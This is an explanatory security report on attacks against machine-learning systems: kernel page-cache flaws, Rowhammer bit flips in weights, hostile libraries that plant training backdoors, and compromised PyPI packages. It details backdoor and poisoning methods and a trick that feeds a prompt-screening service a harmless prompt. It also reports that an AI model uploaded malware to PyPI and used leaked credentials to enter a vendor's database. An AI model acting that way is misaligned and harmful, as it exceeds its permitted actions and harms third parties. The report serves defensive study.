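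After a normal write, the kernel marks the cached page as *dirty*, meaning that it differs from the disk, and later saves it. Copy Fail's write skipped this marking, so the file on disk stayed unchanged. Programs that read the file still got the altered bytes from the cache until the kernel dropped that page, for instance when the machine restarted. Each write changed only four bytes, but a user could repeat it to change more.

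The public exploit was a 732-byte script that altered the cached copy of `su`, a program that runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it. This gave the user control of the machine, including the kind of access that Costales and colleagues assumed. Attackers were using the flaw by 4 May, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026). VulnCheck has counted more than 140 working public exploits, most derived from earlier ones.

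Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), which Max Kellermann found in 2022, was a forerunner of Copy Fail. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* places both in the same family of page-cache flaws. Datadog had published a method of escaping from containers using Dirty Pipe, and it also worked with Copy Fail with few changes.

### Why containers did not help

Containers on one host share its kernel and therefore its page cache. They often share files too, because container images consist of layers, and the host can store a layer once when two images include it. When a container writes to a file in a shared layer, the system normally makes a private copy for that container first. Copy Fail bypassed the normal write path, so the system made no private copy and the change reached every container that read the shared file.

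Im (2026), whose team disclosed the flaw, demonstrated this in *Copy Fail* with two containers on one machine. The attacker controlled a container running a standard Python image, and the other container ran a hardened payment service built on the same image. The attacker altered a cached Python file in the layer they shared, which changed the code that the payment service ran. Many machine-learning containers start from a common base image and are exposed in the same way. Im also gained control of the host from inside a container.

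On a rented GPU machine, the "local user" in a security advisory may be another customer. Together AI's *From 732 bytes to nowhere* (2026) describes this risk on the company's own shared GPU machines, where one customer's job could corrupt programs or libraries that another customer uses. Virtual machines are safer because each has its own kernel and page cache. The CERT Coordination Center says an attacker could not use Copy Fail directly to break out of a virtual machine.

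The emergency response could also disrupt training. Together AI turned off the affected part of the kernel across its machines within hours, without restarting them. Penn State's research computing institute, ICDS, could not do that because its kernel had the vulnerable code built in. It rebooted its cluster on 30 April, which killed every running job, according to its *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026). A training run that stops this way loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

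### Which integrity checks would notice?

Im's explanation of the page cache suggests that some file-integrity checks can detect Copy Fail. Any program that reads the affected file in the ordinary way gets the altered bytes, so a tool that calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) from those bytes should get the wrong hash and raise an alarm. Many warnings nevertheless told administrators that file-integrity checks would miss Copy Fail. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, for example, reports that AIDE, Tripwire and other checksum-based monitors do not detect it, and Im's own table of defences includes the same claim.

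So the answer depends on where a tool gets its bytes:

| Check | What it reads | Would it notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the container image in a registry | The stored image | No |
| Scan of a disk snapshot, or of the disk from another machine | The disk | No |
| Hash of the file on the affected machine, bypassing the page cache | The disk | No |
| Monitor that rehashes only files with a new size or modification time | Nothing, because neither has changed | No |
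| Hash of the file on the affected machine, using ordinary reads | The page cache | Yes, while the altered page is still cached |
| Hash of a running program's memory | The bytes in use | Yes, in principle |

The rows on registry images, disk snapshots and program memory come from Im. The other three follow from how the page cache works, and neither Im nor CERT reports testing them.

An ordinary hash detects tampering only if it runs while the altered file is in memory. If a server checks its checkpoint and loads it a minute later, an attacker can alter the cached file in between. Restarting the machine destroys the evidence, because the kernel rereads the original file from disk and the hash matches again. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warns that forensic examination of the disk may find no tampering.

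### What four bytes can do to a model

The published accounts of Copy Fail describe attacks on system programs, libraries and Python files. None of the accounts cited above reports an altered model or dataset. That Copy Fail could alter one is an inference, though a small one, because the flaw applied to any readable file and the kernel caches a checkpoint the same way it caches a program.

The effect would depend on when the program reads the altered data. If a server has already copied its weights to a GPU, an altered checkpoint has no effect until the server loads it again. A program that maps the checkpoint into memory and calculates directly from the mapping might use the altered weights immediately. A training job could be easier to affect because it rereads its data on every pass, mostly from the page cache. If the dataset stores its labels as a plain list of 32-bit integers, one four-byte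 write could change a label for as long as that page stayed cached. Images are a worse target because changing four bytes in the middle of a compressed image usually just garbles it.

In a checkpoint, four bytes hold one 32-bit weight or two 16-bit ones. A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign $s$, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $f$, and its value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right).$$

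For a weight of 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes $2^{254-127} = 2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Other bits matter far less:

| Format of the weight 0.5 | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
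| 16-bit (half precision) | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Costales and colleagues note that weights typically lie between −1 and 1. Every 32-bit floating-point number in that range has 0 as its top exponent bit, and changing that bit to 1 usually makes the number enormous. An attacker can therefore wreck a model by flipping that bit in almost any weight. That weight then dominates the sums it enters, and the model's answers stop depending on the input in any useful way.

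Some models store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which also limits the damage a flipped bit can do. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps on a scale of 256, so a weight of 64, for example, becomes −64.

### Why a backdoor takes more planning

A backdoor has to leave the model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, because a broken model is easy to notice. The attacker must therefore choose both which weights to change and what values to give them. The closest evidence that an attacker could do this through the page cache is in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). Tol, Islam and colleagues planted a backdoor in a cached weight file, but they used a weakness in memory chips instead of a kernel flaw.

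A memory chip stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses its own rows so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to access the neighbouring data, and there is no software bug to fix. If the flipped bits are in a cached file, the kernel does not detect the change, as with Copy Fail, so it keeps serving the altered version and never saves it to disk.

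Tol and colleagues attacked ResNet-20, a small image classifier whose 8-bit weights occupy 2.2 million bits, by flipping ten of those bits. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.78% to 89.04%, and the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 92.67% of images containing the trigger.

Most of their work went into finding ten bits that the hardware could flip. Only about 0.036% of cells in the memory they profiled were vulnerable, so they designed the backdoor to need at most one flip in each 4,096-byte page. An earlier method, TBT, did not account for this limit and required 44 flips. Only one of those flips was possible on the chip, and with that flip alone the backdoor worked on fewer than 5% of triggered images.

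Copy Fail would have removed this difficulty, because a user could choose which bytes to write and where. The ten flips were on ten different pages, so ten four-byte writes could have made the same changes. The 40-byte patch for the PDF detector would also have taken ten writes, though nobody has reported using Copy Fail for either purpose.

Hammering usually flips unplanned bits too, and *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these flips harm a backdoor. The paper tested OneFlip, an attack that needs to change only one bit in a 32-bit model, on three memory modules. OneFlip worked well on ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the module with the most, it worked on 66.7% of triggered images and cut clean accuracy from about 90% to 64.2%, because the unplanned flips had hit sensitive bits such as signs and exponents.

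Roy and colleagues first map the cells that flip in a particular memory module, then account for every expected flip when deciding where to place each page of weights. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, while accuracy on images without the trigger stayed above 83%. The bit flips account for only part of that success, because the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, can produce the attacker's answer without them. When the weights of ResNet-20 were kept away from vulnerable cells, the trigger still produced that answer 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights, the same as on an untouched model.

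An owner who regularly tests the live model might notice a drop of around five points in clean accuracy. But if they investigated by loading a fresh copy from disk, they would be testing the unaltered weights and wouldn't see the drop.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Large models keep their working weights in GPU memory, which for years seemed safe from Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the A6000. Their attacker has an ordinary account and takes turns with the victim on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker finds a vulnerable cell, frees the memory around it, and relies on the victim's program to reuse that memory for its weights.

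The researchers found only eight bit flips in the four areas of memory they hammered, but a single flip could ruin a model's accuracy. They attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, trying up to 50 positions for each, which took about half an hour per model. When the flip landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. When the flip landed in the fraction, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, though the researchers expected to find one that did if they searched more memory.

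This was crude damage rather than a backdoor, but later attacks gave the attacker more control. *GPUBreach* describes how an attacker can corrupt the GPU's page tables, which map addresses to physical memory, to reach other users' GPU memory and eventually take over the host. An attacker who can write freely to that memory could install a planned set of weight changes like those Costales and colleagues calculated, although combining the two attacks this way is again an inference.

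The GPUBreach researchers also lowered a model's accuracy without changing its weights. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, they changed one branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory, and accuracy fell from 80% to 0%. Comparing the weights with the checkpoint would have shown no difference.

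In all these attacks, the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was assumed to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it uses about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Some owners therefore leave it off. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence.

That defence proved incomplete. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows used to divert the chip's built-in protection. With ECC off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, up to 23,500 times the rate in the first GPU attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same protected block.

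When two bits flip in one block, ECC detects the error but cannot repair it, and the GPU stops working until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused this about once an hour on an A6000 with ECC on, often enough that it would keep interrupting a training job. Three flips in a block are rarer but more dangerous, because ECC can miscorrect the data without reporting an error. The researchers found one such case that they could use to take over the host. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

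The four GPU models vulnerable to the attack all belong to one NVIDIA generation and use GDDR6 memory. The researchers got no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with HBM, the memory used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100.

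## What can a hostile library do inside a training or inference process?

A hostile library runs inside the process that holds the data and weights, so an attacker who gets the victim's program to load one doesn't need a kernel flaw or vulnerable memory chips. Copy Fail and Rowhammer rely on such weaknesses to reach a victim's data from another process.

### How one library can take another's place

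The dynamic linker searches a list of directories and loads the first file it finds with the name a program requests. Someone who can add a directory to the front of that list, or put a file in a directory searched before the real library's, can therefore substitute their own image decoder.

Preloading is a more direct way to get a hostile library into a process. Each process starts with a set of *environment variables*, named settings that it usually inherits from the process that started it. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` lists libraries for the linker to load before all others. If two libraries define a function with the same name, the program normally uses the one that loaded first, so a preloaded library can define its own `read` function, pass each request to the real one, and change the data that comes back. It can also run code as soon as the linker loads it, before the main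 program begins. Developers use preloading for ordinary purposes too, such as trying a faster memory allocator without rebuilding a program.

A loaded library has all the rights of its process because the kernel grants rights to whole processes. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks which account the process runs under, but not which library made the request. The library can therefore open any dataset or checkpoint the training program can, and it can read or change the weights in the program's memory.

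When an ordinary user starts a program that gains administrator rights, such as `su`, the Linux linker ignores most preload settings, since otherwise any user could insert code into the program. But this safeguard applies only when a program gains rights as it starts. If a process that already has administrator rights starts another program with an untrusted user's preload settings, the linker follows them.

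### NVIDIAScape

A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs, exposed a privileged program in this way. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how a container could use the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to take over its host.

As a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs called hooks, one of which runs on the host with administrator rights. By default, hooks of this type inherit environment variables from the container's image, and whoever builds the image chooses those variables. Wiz's researchers used a three-line file to define an image that contained a library and a preload setting pointing to it. The hook ran with the container's files as its working directory, so the linker found the library and loaded it into the privileged hook.

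The mistake was to let a privileged program take its settings from an untrusted image. The linker worked as designed, and the attack involved no memory-safety error.

To prove their access, the researchers ran a harmless command and wrote its output to the host. They did not alter a model, but anyone with administrator access to the host can reach every container on it. Wiz warns that a customer of a shared GPU service could have stolen or manipulated other customers' data and models. A host could be attacked even if it wasn't reachable from the internet, as long as it ran the attacker's image.

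The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode, which uses a standard description of each device to give containers access to it. The flaw also affected the NVIDIA GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on clusters. Wiz lists Operator version 25.3.1 as affected but explains how to install the patched toolkit only on earlier versions, so users of 25.3.1 should check which toolkit version they have.

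Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Users who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the vulnerable hook.

### Python packages can rewrite one another

Most machine-learning programs are written in Python, where a hostile package doesn't need the linker. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows that any package a program imports can replace functions and settings in the others. In the paper's simplest example, a package changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3, which the rest of the program then uses. If the program also calls one of the package's functions, that function can look back through the chain of calls and change the caller's local variables, even those that weren't passed to it.

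Some of their other examples are more useful to an attacker:

- A package replaces the function that runs a vision model, so that a few chosen pixel values produce the attacker's answer.
- It adds hidden instructions to a prompt as the tokeniser receives it, after the program has checked the user's text.
- It intercepts requests to a separate service that screens prompts, and sends that service a harmless prompt instead.
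- It swaps a safe method of shrinking images for an unsafe one, so that a specially prepared picture turns into a different picture when the program resizes it.

These changes require no unusual system calls or network traffic, which security monitors usually look for. Gao and colleagues illustrate the changes with short pieces of code but do not measure how well they work on a deployed service. The changes do rely on real language features, though, and programs import many packages. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's `transformers` library, compared with 14 for `requests`, a common package for web requests.

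### Changing the loss

If a hostile package alters a function that runs the model, it affects the model's answers only while the package is present. An attacker can make a lasting change by interfering with training. Code inside the training process can change any part of the training rule, including the batch, the loss, the gradient, the step size and the weights. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack that changes the loss.

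In a "blind" attack, the attacker contributes code to a training library, then has no further contact with the victim and never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker does know the general task, which helps them choose a trigger. For example, a white pixel would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

During training, the hostile code calculates the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ for each batch. It also copies the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and calculates a backdoor loss $\ell_b$. It then returns a mixture of the two:

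$$\ell = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_b.$$

The rest of the program trains the model on this mixed loss as if it were the normal one, and the dataset on disk never contains a poisoned example.

The difficulty is choosing $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Too much weight on the backdoor ruins the model's ordinary accuracy, too little and the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the right balance depends on data the attacker hasn't seen. The code therefore finds the balance as training runs, by solving

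$$\min_{\alpha_0,\alpha_1 \ge 0} \left\| \alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_b \right\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1.$$

This picks the mixture with the shortest gradient, which keeps the task with the larger gradient from dominating the other. If any direction improves both tasks, a small step along the resulting direction reduces both losses.

The method worked on several kinds of model. In the table, "backdoor accuracy" is how often the model gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present.

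| Normal task | Trigger | Attacker's answer | Normal accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, from a pre-trained model | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Product of the two digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
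| Count faces | One pixel | Which of four people is present | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The attacker doesn't have to do anything to activate the film-review backdoor once the model is in use, because anyone who mentions the director Ed Wood triggers it. The face-counting backdoor is the least accurate, but it turns a fairly harmless model into a tool for identifying people.

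The extra calculations take time and memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by waiting to attack until the model was nearly fully trained, or by altering half the examples in a tenth of the batches. An owner might still notice the slowdown, but only if they knew how long training should take on their hardware with their settings.

### Amplifying a single poisoned sample

A blind backdoor follows a plan fixed in advance, although it adjusts the balance of losses. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that monitors training and acts when it detects a particular sample. Its main target is ONNX Runtime, which runs and trains models on many kinds of hardware.

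ONNX Runtime represents a model as a graph of operations. Before running the graph, ONNX Runtime can rewrite it to make it faster, for example by merging two operations into one, and outside packages can supply these rewrites. Such a package needs access to the numbers that flow through the graph, which in ONNX Runtime's training software include the gradients. A training step has a *backward pass*, which calculates the gradients, and an *optimiser step*, which uses them to update the weights. A hostile package acts between the two, when it can read and change both gradients and weights.

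The backdoor attack needs a partner outside the process, though one person can play both parts. The partner puts a poisoned image, with a trigger and a false label, into data that the victim will train on. They also add a faint pattern that the extension can recognise. If $X_b$ is the image with its trigger, the partner submits

$$X = X_b + \alpha c,$$

where $c$ is a list of random-looking numbers and $\alpha$ is small. The partner and the extension generate the same $c$ from a secret they share beforehand. For each training image, the extension calculates

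$$\rho(X) = \frac{\langle X, c\rangle}{\lVert c \rVert^2},$$

which multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in $c$, adds up the results and divides by the size of the pattern. For an ordinary image the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For a marked image the result is about $\alpha$.

Spreading the mark across the whole image helps it survive the random crops and colour changes that training programs often apply. After such changes, the detector still found 92% to 96% of marked images, but fewer than 16% when the researchers hid the mark in the lowest bit of the pixel values instead.

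When the extension finds a marked image, it subtracts the marking pattern so that the model learns the trigger and not the mark. It then inserts the image into later batches and multiplies its gradient by five. A larger multiplier might make the gradient stand out, so the attack relies mainly on repeating the image.

The table shows how often the trigger made ResNet-18, an image classifier, give the attacker's answer after training with one poisoned image. The trigger was either a visible white square or a subtle warping of the whole image.

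| Dataset | White square, without and with the extension | Warping, without and with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3%, 97.2% | 3.2%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2%, 94.7% | 1.2%, 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1%, 92.9% | 1.2%, 92.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues' results show a success rate above 97% only on CIFAR-10, although their summary claims this for all three datasets. The extension still has a large effect, since one poisoned image did almost nothing without it.

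The amplification settings stated in the paper also don't explain its results, though the attack may work just as well. According to the paper, one image makes up 0.02% of the training data, and repeating it in 200 batches with five times the gradient gives it as much influence as 20% of the data. One image is 0.02% of 5,000 images, but the standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. With the full set, the same settings would give only 2%, and ImageNet is far larger. Either the experiments used smaller sets or the extension repeated the image more often than the paper states.

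The researchers first tested the attack in Python scripts and then built it into ONNX Runtime. The success rates matched to a tenth of a percentage point, but both versions started from the same partly trained model and used the same random seed and poisoned samples. The second test shows that the attack works in ONNX Runtime, but it isn't independent evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

### Reach in different frameworks

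An extension's official access varies a lot between frameworks, according to Rahaman and colleagues.

| Software | Access through the official interface |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime training | Can read and change weights and gradients between the backward pass and the optimiser step |
| PyTorch | No general view of the numbers in the model, but code can attach itself to chosen values or layers and receive their gradients |
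| TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models | Only the inputs declared for one operation, and only while the model answers requests |

A TensorRT extension therefore can't plant a backdoor during training. It can still change a model's answers, and the researchers built one that adds to the score of whichever category the attacker chooses.

These limits apply only to the official interfaces and do not isolate the extension from the rest of the process. Rahaman and colleagues stayed within them because opening network connections or starting programs might alert a security monitor. An attacker who ignored them could use the Python techniques that Gao and colleagues describe, or search the process's memory directly. PyTorch's narrower interface makes an attack less convenient, but it does not protect an owner who has loaded a hostile package.

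Some of the (A)iSpy attacks need no partner. In one, the extension changes the labels of a chosen group of images in memory during the last two passes over the data. The model then assigned the attacker's label to 96% to 100% of that group, and its accuracy on other images fell by less than one percentage point.

In another, the extension adds random noise to the gradients near the end of training. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points across nine combinations of model and dataset, with a range of 0.1 to 2.9. Such a small loss could waste an expensive training run without raising suspicion, because poorly chosen settings could have the same effect.

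### Choosing the noise instead of the weights

A hostile library can also control a model's output by changing its source of randomness. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, demonstrate this on Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn text into images. Such a *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in steps, with the user's prompt guiding each step. With a common method that adds no further randomness along the way, the final image is

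$$x_0 = f_\theta(z_T, c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $z_T$ for the starting noise and $c$ now stands for the prompt. Anyone who controls the noise and knows the prompt can work out the image in advance.

The noise normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. The hostile package replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise the attacker has chosen. For methods that add more noise at each step, it also fixes the seed, so all the later noise is predictable too. The weights remain identical to the official release.

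You et al. measured the attack's success with SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two images match exactly. The attacked program scored 1.00 in all 100 trials on each of three Stable Diffusion models. Without the attack, repeated images from the same prompt scored about 0.18 on the two older models and 0.40 on the newest.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because running the same program with the same noise and prompt should give the same image. People often fix the seed on purpose to reproduce a picture, whereas the attack takes that choice away from them.

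The attack also depends on the attacker predicting the prompt. When the attacker couldn't, similarity to the attacker's image was only 0.222 to 0.279, depending on how strongly the prompt guided the model. That was higher than the 0.066 to 0.109 You and colleagues measured with unpredictable noise, but the attacker was still far from controlling the output. Their claim that the attack works regardless of the user's prompt is therefore too strong.

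The paper also reports that 98% to 100% of the attacked images passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker, even though it should have blocked the target images. However, an attacker can try many noise patterns beforehand and keep one whose image passes, so the result doesn't show that the checker misses most such images. As further evidence, the paper gives a distance of 2.2 to 2.6 between the prompts and the resulting images. It calls this a cosine distance, but a cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the figure must be something else.

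As a defence, You and colleagues pass noise from a quantum device straight to the model. They prove that an attacker has essentially no chance of guessing this noise. But the defence works because the program no longer calls the replaced function, so noise from any trustworthy generator would work equally well. A hostile package could also replace the function that receives the noise, and the proof does not cover that case.

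### What could an audit still find?

You et al. call their attack inherently undetectable. Rahaman et al. conclude that defences aimed at datasets, weights or application code do not detect theirs. The table shows what an auditor could still find if the attacker took no extra steps to hide.

| Audit | Blind backdoor | (A)iSpy backdoor | DiffusionHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the training data | Nothing | The poisoned image | Nothing, because the attack doesn't involve training |
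| Compare the weights with a trusted copy | No trusted copy of a newly trained model exists | No trusted copy of a newly trained model exists | An exact match |
| Search the model for a backdoor | Possibly the trigger | Possibly a white square, but probably not subtle warping | Nothing |
| Run the same weights on a clean machine | The backdoor still works | The backdoor still works | Normal, varied images |
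| Examine the software | Altered loss code | The hostile extension | The replaced function |

The poisoned image in the (A)iSpy attack is in the dataset but hard to find. Rahaman and colleagues tested two filters that look for unusual groups of training samples. The filters found 80% to 100% of the poisoned images when the white square was in 5% of the data, but found nothing when only one image was poisoned. A person might spot the square and the false label, but someone who checked 1,000 random images out of 50,000 would have only a 2% chance of seeing the poisoned one.

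Auditing the finished model works better in some cases. Rahaman and colleagues concede that their extension doesn't hide a visible patch from tools that inspect models. Their evidence of evasion comes from the warping trigger, which its designers had already made hard for those tools to detect. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change to the input that always produces the same answer, gave models backdoored with that trigger about the same scores as clean ones.

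Neural Cleanse found the trigger in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's basic backdoored model. They then added a third term to the loss that trained the model to resist Neural Cleanse's search, which hid the trigger and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. They tested one method from each of three families of defence, though they say their attack can evade any known defence. The result is strong evidence that an attacker can prepare for a particular audit, but weaker evidence that the attack would evade an audit the attacker doesn't expect.

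DiffusionHijack is the easiest to expose. If an owner enters the same prompt twice without fixing the seed, the basic attack produces the same image both times. A more careful attacker could activate it only for the chosen prompt, but then the package would also need to read what users type. Comparing the weights with the official release doesn't reveal the attack because it leaves them unchanged.

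All three attacks change the software, so examining it seems the obvious way to find them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say code review can find their attack, but note that the tests in three popular PyTorch libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Gao and colleagues suggest searching packages for code that overwrites parts of other packages, because legitimate packages rarely do this. Compiled extensions are harder to review because their developers may not publish the source code.

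Five malware-analysis tools did not identify (A)iSpy's files as malicious, which the researchers attribute to a lack of public detection rules for this kind of attack. A digital signature wouldn't help either if the publisher is hostile, because it confirms who released a file, not what the file does. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that checks on compiled files rarely cover prompt templates and configuration text, which can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights or compiled files.

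An auditor also has to examine the stage at which the attack happens. Rahaman and colleagues exported a backdoored model and found that its graph had 49 operations, the same number as the clean model's. This is expected, because the extension acted during training and left only changed weights in the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph at every training step against a signed copy, which would reveal the extra passes through the model that a blind backdoor needs. They assume that the attacker controls only the loss code, but a library with access to the whole process could interfere with the check. With ONNX Runtime, there is also no standard graph to compare with, because its legitimate rewrites depend on the hardware and software versions.

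Rahaman and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of training steps on a separate system. Given the same starting weights and batch, the two systems should calculate nearly the same update unless a hostile library has amplified the gradient on one of them. They have not built this check. It would need to tolerate small rounding differences between systems without missing an attack, and to have a record of each batch that the library could not alter.

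## How do malicious packages get into machine-learning software?

All the attacks above begin with hostile code already inside the victim's process. In Python software, that code usually arrives through pip, which downloads packages from PyPI by default. PyPI is a public site where anyone can register an unused name and upload code under it. An attacker can trick people into installing the wrong package, or put malware into a package people already trust by stealing a maintainer's credentials or taking over the system that builds releases.

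### Installing the wrong package

An attacker can publish a malicious package under a misspelling or plausible variant of a popular package's name, then wait for someone to type that name by mistake. In January 2025 the security company Positive Technologies found two such packages, `deepseeek` and `deepseekai`, which posed as tools for the DeepSeek language models. They collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and API keys (secret strings that let a program use a paid service).

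Another package, `hermes-px`, imitated a real AI development kit. The security company JFrog identified `hermes-px` as malicious, according to VPNCentral's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts*. The package also contained a leaked prompt from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which probably made it look more capable to developers who tried it.

In a *dependency confusion* attack, an attacker learns the name of a private package and uploads a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. Some projects keep packages on their own index and tell pip to search it as well as PyPI. By default, pip pools what it finds in both places and usually picks the package with the highest version number, regardless of who uploaded it. The attacker can therefore give the public package a higher version number and have pip install it, even if nobody mistypes the name.

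In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, required a package called `torchtriton` that PyTorch hosted on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public package index, and pip installed that one instead. PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was not affected. The malware ran only if a program imported the package. It collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

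Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 also published malware on PyPI, during a security exercise that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. According to the security company Sophos, the model found a document with instructions for developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, so it uploaded a malicious one. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that 15 real systems installed the package and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

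### Stolen credentials and the March compromise of LiteLLM

Attackers who steal a maintainer's credentials can publish a new version of a package that people already use, so they don't need to trick anyone with a misleading name. Some machines will install the new version automatically.

LiteLLM, an open-source Python package, lets a program call more than 100 language-model services in a single format. Many companies run it as a gateway between their applications and those services. Such a gateway may hold API keys for the model providers, database passwords and the settings that control which model receives each request (Microsoft, 2026). One compromised gateway can therefore expose every model account a company uses.

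According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers first compromised LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. They uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Both versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The packages contained code that searched for passwords, keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address resembling one of LiteLLM's own.

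LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its build process. Five days earlier, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers had changed the version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site where developers store and build code. The tags now pointed to a release that stole credentials. A build system is a valuable place to run such code because it often holds the credentials for publishing packages. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, cites a report by PyPI's security team that the attackers published the bad versions with a token stolen through Trivy. (A token is a string that lets a program act on behalf of an account without its password.)

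A mistake in the malware helped to expose it. LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran malicious code whenever Python started, and that code started another Python process, which ran it again. Snyk reports that one user's machine ran out of memory as a result. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings, and the news spread within the hour.

In May, attackers compromised another machine-learning package. LiteLLM (2026) reports that their attack hit more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, a package for using Mistral's models. The malware in `mistralai` ran only when a program imported the package.

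### How LiteLLM's own pipeline released malware

After March, LiteLLM moved its release code to a separate repository and started signing its container images. Park also lists Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that accepts uploads from a specified build process without a stored PyPI token. But on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

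In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository without noticing that it contained a master key. The key gave access to an experimental platform that LiteLLM used to run coding agents, which are AI programs that write and submit code. Staff soon spotted the mistake, overwrote the file's history and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

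The platform needed GitHub access so its agents could submit code. LiteLLM had given it a token from the personal account of the GitHub organisation's owner, with all the owner's permissions. An account with limited rights would have been safer. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token. GitHub had issued the token after a two-factor login, so the attacker could perform even sensitive actions without a second check.

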